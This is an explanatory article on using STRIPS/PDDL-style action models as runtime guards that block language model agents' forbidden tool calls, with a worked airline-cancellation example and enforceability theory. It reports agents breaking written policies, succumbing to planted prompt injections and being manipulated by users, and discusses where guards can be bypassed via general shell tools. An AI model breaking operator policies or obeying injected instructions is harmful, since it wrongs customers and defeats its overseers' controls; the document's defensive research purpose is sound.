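# Can symbolic action models enforce safety constraints on language model agents?

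## Symbolic action models, language model agents and runtime guards

A symbolic action model is a formal description of what an agent can do. For each action, it lists preconditions, which must hold before the agent may take the action, and effects, which are the changes the action makes. Researchers in automated planning have written such models since about 1970 so that programs could find sequences of actions that reach a goal. More recently, several groups have used these models, or similar ones, in guards. A guard is a program that sits between a language model and its tools, checks each proposed action against the description, and blocks the action if a precondition fails. Whether a guard can enforce a safety rule depends on what the description contains, where the guard gets its facts, and whether the agent can bypass the guard.

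### How an agent acts, and what a rule in its prompt can do

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a host program gives it a list of functions, called tools, and runs one whenever the model's output contains a correctly formatted request. This request, known as a tool call, names the function and supplies its arguments. The host appends the function's result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The calls and results so far make up the trace.

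A much-studied example is the airline domain of *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which the agent does customer service and a second language model plays the customer. The domain comes from *τ-bench* (2024), and its flights, prices and written policy are invented. The agent's prompt contains the whole policy and an instruction to always follow it. In each turn the agent may message the customer or make a tool call, but not both. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists fourteen tools for this agent, including `get_flight_status`, `book_reservation` and `cancel_reservation`.

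Under the policy, the agent may not cancel a reservation once the customer has flown any part of it. Before then, the agent may cancel only on one of four grounds, such as a booking made within the last 24 hours. The policy also warns that "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met". Given a well-formed request, the cancellation function may check that the reservation exists, but it then sets the status to cancelled and returns no error, even if the policy forbids the cancellation. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) call such a tool policy-permissive in *Reason Less, Verify More*. A self-enforcing tool checks the rule itself. For example, a retail function that cancels only pending orders raises an error for any other order and changes nothing.

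With a permissive tool, compliance depends entirely on the prompt. A rule in the prompt changes the probabilities of what the model writes next, usually making compliance much more likely. But the host program doesn't check the rule, so it processes a forbidden cancellation just as it would a permitted one. When Reddy and colleagues ran the small model gpt-4o-mini on the airline tasks, 78% of the failures they observed were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error.

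Stronger models break fewer rules. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with the airline policy in the prompt and no guard, and counted violations over 50 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed 28 violations, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 committed 11, and 82% of its tasks had none. Some of these violations may not have been wrongful cancellations, because one rule requires the agent to check whether the customer has already flown before every cancellation, and skipping the check counts even if the customer never boarded. With gpt-5.2, Reddy and colleagues' guard rejected at least one call in 43 of 250 runs. Some of those rejections may have been mistaken, since one of the guard's four checks had been right only 5% of the time on the smaller model.

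All of these models have newer versions, and the rates will probably keep falling. But a low rate applies only to one model with one prompt on one set of tasks. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same prompt can produce very different behaviour after an update to the model's weights. The model also reads the rule alongside text from customers and tool results, some of it hostile. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five unguarded Qwen models on a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent. Direct attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time.

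### STRIPS and PDDL

The notation for preconditions and effects comes from robotics. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a problem solver for a robot that moves between places and pushes boxes. The solver represents the robot's situation as a set of logical statements, such as "the robot is at *a*". In the simplified version now in common use, a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and a fact that can change over time is called a fluent.

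An action in STRIPS has a name with parameters, a precondition, and effects in the form of two lists. The add list contains the facts that become true and the delete list those that the model can no longer vouch for. Moving the robot from *a* to *b* deletes "the robot is at *a*" and adds "the robot is at *b*". If the precondition of action *a* holds in state *s*, the next state is

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a)$$

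Anything on neither list stays the same. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this convention to deal with the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action does not change. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state satisfying the goal. Each action's precondition must hold in the state that the previous actions produced.

Nilsson and Fikes also distinguished an operator from the routine that goes with it. Applying the operator edits a set of statements inside a computer, whereas running the routine makes the robot move. A guard for an airline agent has the same two layers. The `cancel` operator in the model predicts what the airline's function will change, but the prediction may not match what the function does.

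In 1998 the committee of a planning competition published a common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, meant it to express the "physics" of a domain, which is what actions are possible and what they do. Actions make facts false through negated effects instead of a delete list, and a predicate that the effects do not mention keeps its truth value. Unless the author declares otherwise, any fact missing from the initial description counts as false (the closed-world assumption). Preconditions can use "or", "not" and quantifiers over objects, while effects are more restricted.

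A precondition concerns one state. Many rules concern the whole course of events, and here the language took some time to settle. The 1998 version had a field for safety constraints, but a plan could violate a constraint along the way as long as it had repaired the damage by the end. According to ICAPS's *PDDL papers*, a planning conference's list of the language's versions, the subset for the 2000 competition left these constraints out, along with other features that nobody had used in the competition. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, then introduced constraints on the full trajectory, the sequence of states that a plan passes through. Four of their operators matter most for safety rules:

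| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(always p)` | p holds in every state |
| `(sometime p)` | p holds in at least one state |
| `(at-most-once p)` | p holds during at most one unbroken stretch |
| `(sometime-before p q)` | if p ever holds, q held in an earlier state |

*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses `always` to require that no block ever rests on a fragile one. In *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a worker has to tighten two nuts, and a `sometime-before` constraint requires the first to be tightened before the second. A plan that tightens them in reverse order is invalid even if it satisfies every precondition and reaches the goal.

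Gerevini and Long did not allow these operators inside preconditions. To require that the customer confirmed before the agent cancelled, a model's author must either write a separate trajectory constraint or have the confirmation add a fluent, such as `confirmed(r)`, which the precondition of `cancel` can then require.

### From finding plans to blocking calls

A planner takes a model, an initial state and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions. A guard has the easier job of checking one proposed call against the model and the current state, while the language model chooses the calls. *NOMOS* (2026) defines this interface as a single function that takes a tool, its arguments and facts, and returns "allow" or "block", with the broken rule attached to a block. Such a function doesn't need a goal or a second language model.

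The same symbolic model can be used both to plan and to check actions. In the robot system of Byrd and colleagues, an engineer writes a single PDDL domain. A symbolic planner uses it to solve the parts of a task that the domain covers, and the system uses the same preconditions to catch invalid actions that the language model proposes. In a small test of ten tasks on a four-legged robot, this combination succeeded every time, against 50% for the language model alone and 30% for the symbolic planner alone. He and colleagues also apply rules at both stages. Their system checks the whole plan before the first call and then checks each call, because the agent may stray from the plan. *MetaAct* (2026) places today's guards in a line of work that runs from STRIPS preconditions through shields, which also block calls that would make a later violation unavoidable.

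A missing precondition is easier to notice in a planner's model than in a guard's. The planner's mistake tends to show up when the robot tries the plan and fails, whereas the guard lets the call through and the tool may well do exactly what the agent requested.

### Executability conditions and permission conditions

That difference depends on what kind of precondition is missing. An action fails if its executability conditions are not met. For example, a robot cannot pick up a box in another room, and an airline cannot cancel a reservation that does not exist. An action that violates a permission condition would still work, but it is forbidden. The 24-hour limit on cancellations is a permission condition because the airline's function would also cancel a month-old booking.

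Gerevini and Long had this distinction in mind when they allowed constraints in the description of a domain as well as in a particular problem. They wrote that some of these constraints are "not physical limitations" but legal requirements or operating procedures that every valid plan must respect. Xu and colleagues' plan checker makes a similar distinction. It reports a precondition violation when an action could not have run in the model, and a safety violation when the whole plan could have run but breaks a constraint.

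People who write guards often put both kinds of condition in the same precondition, where the notation doesn't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires considering what the tool would do if the call went ahead with the condition unmet. A condition can change kind even if the rule stays the same. If the airline's programmers built the 24-hour check into the cancellation function, it would become an executability condition, and the guard's copy would be redundant.

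Reddy and colleagues found that their four checks raised gpt-4o-mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0% but added little in the retail domain, where the tools enforce their own rules. A guard is most useful for checking permission conditions that the tools don't enforce. The guard's author also gets the least feedback from the environment about these conditions, because forgetting one produces a normal-looking result, whereas a forgotten executability condition eventually produces an error message.

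### An airline agent with five tools

A reduced version of the airline domain is enough to show how a guard works. The agent has five tools, where *u* stands for a user, *r* for a reservation and *f* for a choice of flights:

| Tool | What it does | Changes the database |
|---|---|---|
| `get_reservation(r)` | returns the owner, flights, booking time and status of r | no |
| `check_flown(r)` | returns whether the customer has flown any flight on r | no |
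| `book(u, f)` | creates an active reservation owned by u | yes |
| `cancel(u, r)` | makes r inactive and a refund due | yes |
| `refund(u, r)` | pays out a refund that is due on r | yes |

Cancellation is the action to model first, because agents get it wrong so often. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports on a guard in the full airline domain that refused 33 calls, of which 14 were ineligible cancellations, the largest group. In PDDL the action reads:

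```
(:action cancel
   :parameters (?u - user ?r - reservation)
   :precondition (and (owns ?u ?r)
                      (none_flown ?r)
                      (booked_within_24h ?r))
   :effect (and (not (active ?r))
                (refund_due ?r)))
```

Cancelling reservation *r* requires that the user own it, that none of its flights have been flown, and that the booking be at most 24 hours old. The action's effects delete `active(r)` and add `refund_due(r)`. All three conditions are permission conditions if the airline's function checks only that *r* exists. This example omits the benchmark's other three grounds for cancelling, as does the worked example by He and colleagues.

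The second condition is the positive fact `none_flown(r)` rather than the negation of `flown(r)`. Under the closed-world assumption, a missing `flown(r)` counts as false, so a guard that required "not flown" would allow the cancellation even if nobody had checked. The positive fact has to be established, here by a call to `check_flown`. The list of conditions is still incomplete, because it doesn't stop the agent from cancelling the same reservation twice. This is a small instance of the qualification problem, the difficulty of listing every condition that matters.

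The benchmark's policy sets the current time at 15:00 on 15 May 2024. Suppose a customer, Mia, has two reservations and has flown on neither. She booked R1 at 20:00 on 14 May, 19 hours ago, and R2 at 09:00 on 14 May, 30 hours ago.

Mia asks to cancel R1. The agent calls `get_reservation(R1)` and `check_flown(R1)`. Neither call changes the database, so the guard lets both through, and their results put four facts into the recorded state:

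`owns(Mia, R1)`, `active(R1)`, `none_flown(R1)`, `booked_within_24h(R1)`

The agent now proposes `cancel(Mia, R1)`. The guard substitutes Mia for `?u` and R1 for `?r`, finds all three required facts, and passes the call to the airline's function. Once the function has run, the effects turn the state into:

`owns(Mia, R1)`, `none_flown(R1)`, `booked_within_24h(R1)`, `refund_due(R1)`

If the model of `refund` requires `refund_due(r)`, a call to `refund(Mia, R1)` passes at this point and would have failed a moment earlier.

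Then Mia asks to cancel R2 as well. The agent looks it up, and the state gains the same facts as before except `booked_within_24h(R2)`, because the recorded booking time is 30 hours ago. Mia insists that she booked it this morning. The agent accepts this and proposes `cancel(Mia, R2)`. One required fact is missing, so the guard blocks the call. The airline's function never runs, R2 stays active, and the agent receives a message naming the condition that failed. Without a guard, the permissive function would have cancelled R2 and reported success. Mia's claim doesn't affect the verdict because it never enters the recorded state. Sankar and colleagues also take facts from the backend, so that the model cannot satisfy a rule by asserting that a customer has already approved something.

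### The guarantee in plain words

The guard prevents every forbidden call from running if the rules are correct, the recorded facts are true, and every consequential action passes through it.

That guarantee does not depend on the language model. The model may be weak, confused by a long conversation, or following instructions that an attacker planted in a tool result, and R2 still will not be cancelled. No prompt can guarantee this, however it is worded. But the guarantee covers only forbidden calls. It does not ensure that Mia gets what she is entitled to, since an agent can follow every rule and still fail to help her.

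Sankar and colleagues prove the narrower claim that, if their guard's observations match the environment and every consequential call passes through it, the agent cannot cause a change that the written policy denies. The guard enforces what the airline meant only if the rules are also right. If the airline meant 24 hours from payment, a guard that counts from booking would consistently enforce the wrong deadline. Similarly, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) states that a certified guard's guarantee of enforcement is relative to fixed predicates and does not amount to "universal semantic safety".

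*LEANGUARD* tested five Qwen models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Without the guard, the models executed at least 33 calls that the written policy forbids, and with it they executed none. The proof implies this zero, because the guard enforces the same policy that defines a violation. As a measure independent of that policy, a language model judge compared the executed calls with the benchmark's original text, and it flagged 9.7% of episodes without the guard and 5.6% with it. Some of the remaining 5.6% will be the judge's mistakes, and some will be breaches of rules missing from the formal policy.

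## Choosing rules that a guard can enforce

A guard enforces rules by blocking calls, which works for some rules but not others. For example, it can stop the agent from cancelling R2, but it cannot make the agent pay out the refund on R1. Before writing any preconditions, the guard's author therefore has to sort the policy's rules by their logical form and by whether a program can detect when the agent is about to break them.

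### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the same discount being given twice. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every emergency call being answered. Both terms come from the study of concurrent programs, and "safety" in this sense doesn't depend on how harmful the bad thing is.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the two ideas exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A property *P* is the set of runs that a rule allows. Let σ be a run, σ<sub>i</sub> its first *i* states, and β any continuation. Then *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ,

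$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

This means that every run that breaks the rule reaches a point after which nothing can repair it. Once the agent has cancelled a flown reservation, for instance, no later step changes the fact that it did so. *P* is a liveness property if, for every finite beginning α of a run,

$$\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

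No finite sequence of steps can permanently break a rule of this kind. For example, an agent that owes a refund could still pay it at the next step, however long the customer has waited.

Many rules combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part excludes runs that reach a point after which no continuation can comply, while the liveness part excludes runs that could still comply at every point but never do.

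### What a guard can enforce by blocking

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and terminates it just before a violation. The monitor can base its decision only on the steps taken so far. It must stop the program before a run breaks the rule, even if a later step would repair the violation, because the program might end before taking that step. It therefore rejects every continuation of that run too. It must also reject any bad run after finitely many steps. Any rule that can be enforced this way is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce other kinds of rules.

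Schneider also considered a milder monitor that notifies the program and lets it continue, as the airline guard does. This milder monitor does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a certain number of seconds. Time keeps passing after the monitor terminates the program, so the monitor cannot prevent the violation. If the limit counts execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit, although the user still doesn't get the resource.

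The following rules for the five-tool airline agent show the differences. The first comes from the benchmark's policy and the others are invented.

| Rule | Form | What a blocking guard can do |
|---|---|---|
| Never cancel a reservation if the customer has flown any part of it | safety | enforce it |
| Pay every refund that is due | liveness | nothing, because the agent can simply stop |
| Pay every refund that is due exactly once | safety and liveness | block a second payment, but not force the first |
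| Pay every refund within an hour of the cancellation | safety | nothing, because the hour passes anyway |

A guard's author can replace a liveness rule with one that the guard can check. In Schneider's example, a seller who has taken a customer's money may do nothing except deliver the service. In the airline domain, the guard could block every call other than `refund` while a refund is due. This makes it harder for the agent to forget the refund, but an agent that stops working altogether still complies without issuing it. The new rule also blocks harmless calls, such as looking up the reservation again to check the amount.

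For safety properties, substitution is more dependable. If a stricter rule implies the original one, a guard that enforces the stricter rule also enforces the original. However, it may also forbid runs that the original rule allows, and in the extreme case it forbids every run.

By Schneider's argument, a guard also can't enforce rules about information flow. Whether a message leaks a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single run can't show that. Monitors meant to prevent leaks instead enforce a stricter safety property, such as a ban on sending anything after reading a certain file.

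### Edit automata

A monitor with more powers can enforce more rules. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress single actions, insert actions of their own, or do both. A monitor that can do both is an edit automaton.

Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market in which a buyer who takes apples must also pay for them, in either order. A monitor that can only halt the buyer must either allow `take` and risk that the buyer never pays, or halt a buyer who may have been about to pay. An edit automaton can instead hold `take` back until the buyer issues `pay`, then release both. Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce any property on runs that eventually end, by withholding all actions until the sequence so far is legal.

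Two years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended the analysis to runs that may go on forever in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. In this setting, edit automata can enforce every safety property that a program can decide and that permits doing nothing. They can also enforce some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit". They cannot enforce a rule that every opened resource must eventually be closed if the program can keep several open at once. The same problem would arise for refunds if the agent always cancelled another reservation before paying the previous refund. Some refund would always be outstanding, so the automaton could never release the calls.

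Withholding an action also requires the program to continue without that action's result. Language model agents usually can't, because they read the result of each call before choosing the next one. For such agents, the monitor must pass each permitted action before it sees the next. According to the 2003 report, even an edit automaton enforces only safety properties under this constraint if the program may attempt any actions in any order.

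A guard could try to get around this by holding back `cancel` and telling the agent that it had succeeded, using the action's effects to predict what the airline's function would do, but Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot fake an action that needs an outside system. For example, it can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should never have gone out. A guard that has to answer each call immediately should therefore enforce safety properties, while obligations to act need methods that look further ahead.

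### Rules that only a judge can apply

A rule can be a safety property and still be impossible to check reliably. *What Can Be Enforced?* applies Schneider's theory to an assistant that sends emails and transfers money, and gives it three rules. The assistant may not transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in one day, it may send nothing after the user revokes its access, and it may not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. All three are safety properties. A program can check the first by adding up transfers and the second by recording the revocation. The third depends on whether a text contains personal information, which only a fallible judge, such as another language model, can evaluate.

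*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how many rules in practice are precise enough for a program to check. The group, based at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed benchmarks for agent security and safety, classified the rules in three sets of requirements, and ran agents with and without guards.

### Most benchmarks state no checkable rules

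For the review, Hong and colleagues searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and narrowed 553 candidates down to 80 benchmarks. They then checked whether each benchmark gave the agent requirements or prohibitions precise enough to verify from its actions.

| What the benchmark states | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No security or safety requirements | 49 | 61% |
| Only general goals | 19 | 24% |
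| Verifiable rules for the agent | 5 | 6% |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks | 2 | 2.5% |
| Unclear | 5 | 6% |

The first two rows make up the 85% that state no verifiable requirements. A typical general goal is "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", which doesn't define "unsafe". Benchmarks in the largest group test whether the agent follows norms it was never given. AgentHarm, for example, tests whether an agent refuses to forge a passport without telling it that safety takes priority over the user's request.

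Hong and colleagues considered recovering such unstated rules from the expected answers, but found that the answers conflicted. In one task in CRMArena-Pro, a customer relations benchmark, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead should be considered qualified in view of recent discussions. In another task, it is supposed to answer nearly the same question, so no single rule fits both.

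These figures describe what researchers test, and companies may have more precise rules for the agents they deploy. An airline, for example, has a written cancellation policy even if no benchmark includes it.

### Three quarters of the rules were enforceable

Hong and colleagues next selected two of the five benchmarks with verifiable rules: the airline domain of τ²-Bench and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. They added MedAgentBench, in which an agent works with electronic medical records, to cover a field where mistakes have serious consequences.

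MedAgentBench had no security or safety policy, so language models wrote one. GPT-5.2 produced 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools. An automated hazard analysis with GPT-5 then produced 5,138 candidate requirements, which the researchers sampled, merged and split until 38 remained. No medical expert reviewed the result, and a few of the requirements were impossible to apply with the available tools.

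After removing sentences that were not requirements on the agent, Hong and colleagues judged by hand whether program code could plausibly enforce each of the rest:

| Benchmark | Author of the policy | Requirements | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline | people | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | people | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | language models | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

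The generated policy lowers the overall rate. In the two policies that people wrote, 59 of 69 requirements (86%) were enforceable. Both of those benchmarks were chosen because their rules were verifiable, so neither the overall rate nor the 86% is an estimate for company policies in general.

A requirement counted as enforceable if at least one of six kinds of check could enforce it. Most of the examples that Hong and colleagues give come from an airline:

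| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| API validation | Before a cancellation, compare the user with the ticket's owner |
| Schema constraint | Reject output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user |
| User confirmation | Have the program, not the model, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation |
| Response template | After a cancellation, show a fixed summary instead of the model's own text |
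| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the user has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep data about other passengers away from the agent |

API validation checks a call's arguments against the database before the call runs, as a precondition does. It alone covers 81% of the enforceable requirements in the airline domain, 65% in the car domain and 47% in the medical records domain. Together with schema constraints, confirmations and templates, it covers 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements, or 95%. The other five, all medical, need temporal logic or information flow control, which take more work to build. Even the login rule in the table can become an ordinary precondition, in the same way as a customer's confirmation.

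A requirement can be enforceable even if no one has built the check for it. Hong and colleagues implemented 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements for the medical records. One of the others was already part of the benchmark, and the remaining ten needed medical knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

### Agents with and without the checks

In the third part of the study, agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-5 attempted the tasks with the full policy in their prompts. In the runs without guards, the same checks recorded violations but did not block anything. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one recorded violation and the share that the agent completed on the first try.

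| Benchmark and model | Violations, no guard | Success, no guard | Success, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Hong and colleagues also had a language model write 50 medical tasks in which the user tries to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule. GPT-5 broke at least one rule in 62% of the tasks.

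With the guards on, the violation rate was zero by construction, as in the *LEANGUARD* tests. CAR-bench's separate score for following its policy, which relies partly on a language model judge, rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

The unguarded rates are approximate because some checks need an argument that the original tool doesn't take, such as the user's identity for a cancellation. For these checks, the researchers rewound the run to just before the call and asked the model to repeat it with the extra argument. If the model couldn't supply the argument, they counted the task as a violation, even though the original call might have been legitimate. If the model kept choosing a different call, they recorded the outcome as unknown, which happened in 10% of GPT-5's airline tasks.

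Despite a common worry, guards did not stop agents from finishing their work in any of these comparisons. The improvements in the car and on the medical records were statistically significant. In the airline domain, which had only 50 tasks, GPT-4o gained six tasks and GPT-5 gained one, and either gain could be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that guards help because the agent learns from an error message which requirement its call would have broken, so it can try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result. The gain that Reddy and colleagues measured in the airline domain also came from simple checks, a few Python conditions on the arguments and the database.

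### Rules that resisted enforcement

Hong and colleagues could not find a check for 33 of the 126 requirements, and 23 of those were in the medical policy. They describe four recurring kinds:

- **Persona and style.** A medical assistant has to remain neutral and avoid offering medical judgements.
- **No fabricated information.** The airline agent may pass on only what the user or the tools have provided.
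- **Following a procedure.** When booking a flight, the agent should get the customer's details first and the details of the trip afterwards.
- **Common sense.** The agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which leaves open what counts as an explicit request.

These rules are difficult to enforce because the violation occurs in the conversation, which a guard on tool calls doesn't monitor, or because recognising it requires understanding language. The difficulty doesn't come from liveness. The ban on fabrication is a safety property, since a fabricated flight time is a bad thing that happens at a definite moment. Hong and colleagues recommend language model judges for such rules, though these judges make errors.

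A rule's author can also reword it so that a program can check it. The booking procedure becomes enforceable if one agent collects the customer's details and then hands over to a second agent for the trip, but this requires redesigning the system. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user's response exactly matches the word "compensation".

That version is easy to check, but it is a different rule. A customer who writes "I want something back for this delay" has made an explicit request and gets nothing. If the program just searches for the word, a customer who writes "I'm not after compensation" unlocks the tool. The agent can also still promise compensation in a message, which the guard does not check. Enforcing the new rule therefore doesn't enforce the old one, because it allows some things the old one forbids. Removing the compensation tools would at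 least guarantee that no customer receives an unrequested payment, but it would also deny payment to customers who ask for it and deserve it. Choosing between these versions means deciding the airline's policy, so a programmer shouldn't do it alone.

### Why general-purpose agents are harder to cover

All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the agent test agents built for a single domain. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, such as coding assistants and agents that operate a computer, has such rules, and only one has verifiable rules for individual tasks. An airline can write down when its agent may use each tool, but nobody can list in advance everything people will ask a general-purpose agent to do.

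Writing new rules for each task doesn't solve the problem. If a language model writes them, the guarantee depends on a language model again. If the user has to write them in a formal notation before every request, few people will bother.

Rules are also harder to enforce when an agent's tools offer many ways to do the same thing. Schneider noted that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its author has identified every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. An airline agent has one function that cancels reservations, but an agent with a command line can copy a file with a copy command, a text editor or a short script. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a file that the agent copied from any server on a list and has not rewritten since. The policy can state this rule directly if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying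 files. If the agent uses a general shell tool instead, the guard receives each command only as a string of text, and the policy can only approximate the rule.

Replacing general tools with specific ones can therefore make an agent easier to guard. Hong and colleagues did this for the medical records, where the original benchmark lets the agent compose its own web requests. Before adding any checks, they replaced the two general tools with eight specific ones. Recorded violations fell from 39% of tasks to 23%, and from 78% to 62% when the user was trying to cause them. Task completion also fell, from 64% to 59%, but rose to 67% when the guards were added.

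## Writing preconditions and the problem of unlisted conditions

After choosing a rule, a guard's author writes down the conditions under which the agent may act. Adding `active(r)` to the three conditions of `cancel` stops the agent from cancelling the same reservation twice, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. Planning researchers have worked on the difficulty of listing every condition, known as the qualification problem, since the 1970s, but their main remedy suits a planner much better than a guard.

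### The rowboat and the potato

As John McCarthy explained in *Circumscription* (1980), even crossing a river in a rowboat has an open-ended list of conditions. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more conditions soon makes a rule for using the boat almost impossible to apply, and people can still think of others.

McCarthy made the same point with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A listener suggests walking upstream to a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. Given the intended solution, the listener objects that the boat might leak or lack oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it. The bridge is an unlisted way to cross, while the leak is an unlisted condition on using the boat. A guard's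 author can likewise overlook another tool that cancels reservations or a condition on `cancel`.

The field's standard example, also from McCarthy, is a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tail pipe. Drivers don't check for one. Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* explains why "no potato in the tail pipe" should not be an ordinary precondition. A planner would have to verify it before every trip, along with countless other unlikely obstacles. Even after that check, someone could block the pipe while the driver walked to the door.

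In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith distinguish three difficulties. The model's vocabulary may be unable to express some conditions, there may be too many conditions to write down, and checking them all may take too long. Checking time matters less for a guard, which judges one proposed call at a time, but vocabulary matters a great deal. If the recorded state doesn't include who is travelling, no precondition can refer to a second passenger. Ginsberg and Smith deliberately did not address conditions that the vocabulary cannot express.

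### Assuming that nothing is abnormal

McCarthy's remedy was to let a program assume that nothing prevents an action unless the known facts imply that something does. A common way to write this uses a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", which covers all the unusual obstacles at once:

$$\mathrm{Poss}(\mathit{start}, s) \leftrightarrow \mathrm{KeyTurned}(s) \land \neg\mathrm{Ab}(\mathit{start}, s)$$

$$\mathrm{Potato}(s) \rightarrow \mathrm{Ab}(\mathit{start}, s)$$

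In situation *s*, the engine can start exactly when the driver has turned the key and nothing abnormal prevents it. A potato in the tailpipe counts as abnormal, and the modeler can later add other abnormalities, such as a dead battery or a cut wire, without changing the formula for starting the engine.

By themselves, these formulas don't imply that the car will start, because they leave open whether something abnormal is present. Circumscription fills this gap by assuming that a predicate applies to as few things as the known facts allow. Let *A*(*P*) be a sentence containing everything known about a predicate *P*. Circumscribing *P* adds the following statement for every predicate Φ that the language can express:

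$$A(\Phi) \land \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x)) \;\rightarrow\; \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x))$$

If Φ fits all the known facts about *P* and applies only to things that *P* applies to, then *P* applies to nothing else. In one of McCarthy's examples, the known facts are that A, B and C are blocks, and it follows by circumscription that there are no other blocks. When nothing suggests a potato or any other obstacle, circumscribing Ab leads to the conclusion that the car will start. If someone then reports a potato, that conclusion no longer follows. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because extra premises can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

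McCarthy was clear that the result is a conjecture. In a puzzle, people accept by convention that there are no unmentioned obstacles, but someone at a real river would treat the absence of obstacles as a hypothesis. A program could act on the hypothesis at once, or more cautiously look for facts that might overturn it.

### Anomalous models

Circumscription also has a technical flaw, which Vladimir Lifschitz pointed out in 1987. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, illustrates it with someone who puts a potato into the tail pipe and then tries to start the engine. Nothing suggests that the potato won't go in, so one would expect the engine to fail. But the formulas allow two outcomes with a single abnormality each:

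| Outcome | Putting in the potato | Starting the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | works | abnormal, because the pipe is blocked |
| Anomalous | abnormal, for no reason | works |

Neither outcome contains an unnecessary abnormality, so circumscription allows both and cannot predict that the engine won't start. Thielscher argues that this happens because circumscription ignores causes. The potato explains why the engine doesn't start, but nothing explains why the potato wouldn't go in.

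Thielscher's solution treats "this action is disqualified" as a fluent. The program assumes that the fluent is false at the start and lets it change only as a direct or indirect effect of an action. Putting the potato in the tailpipe blocks the pipe, which disqualifies starting the engine. No earlier event disqualifies putting in the potato, so the program concludes that the potato goes in and the engine does not start. Thielscher also allows for "miraculous" disqualifications, which the program assumes only when it observes a failure that none of the listed abnormalities can explain.

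Anomalous models are a minor concern for a guard that checks one call at a time, since it can check whether one action worked before evaluating the next. They matter more if the guard has to predict the outcome of several calls. Thielscher's method for handling surprises is less useful to a guard, because it starts from an observed failure, and a forbidden call to a permissive tool doesn't fail.

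### Checking the result against general constraints

In Ginsberg and Smith's approach, the modeler writes general constraints on the world, such as "no two blocks can be in the same place", and marks the ones that can block a given action, rather than listing obstacles separately for each action. The program works out what the action would do if the marked constraints didn't exist. If the result violates one of them, the action cannot go ahead.

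For example, a single constraint can state that no two blocks may occupy the same place. Moving block A onto block B then fails if C is already there. But if A and B stand side by side, joined by a rod, moving A to B's position succeeds because it pushes B along. A list of obstacles would need an exception for joined blocks, and an exception to that exception for when a third block stops B from moving. The list would also need on the order of *n*² entries for *n* separate blocks, all of which the single constraint replaces.

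The author still has to mark the constraints, because a constraint doesn't determine which of the conflicting conditions will change. An engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust, but a potato in the exhaust might stop the engine, or the engine might blow out the potato. Ginsberg and Smith remark that a potato in an exhaust nozzle would surely not keep the space shuttle on the ground.

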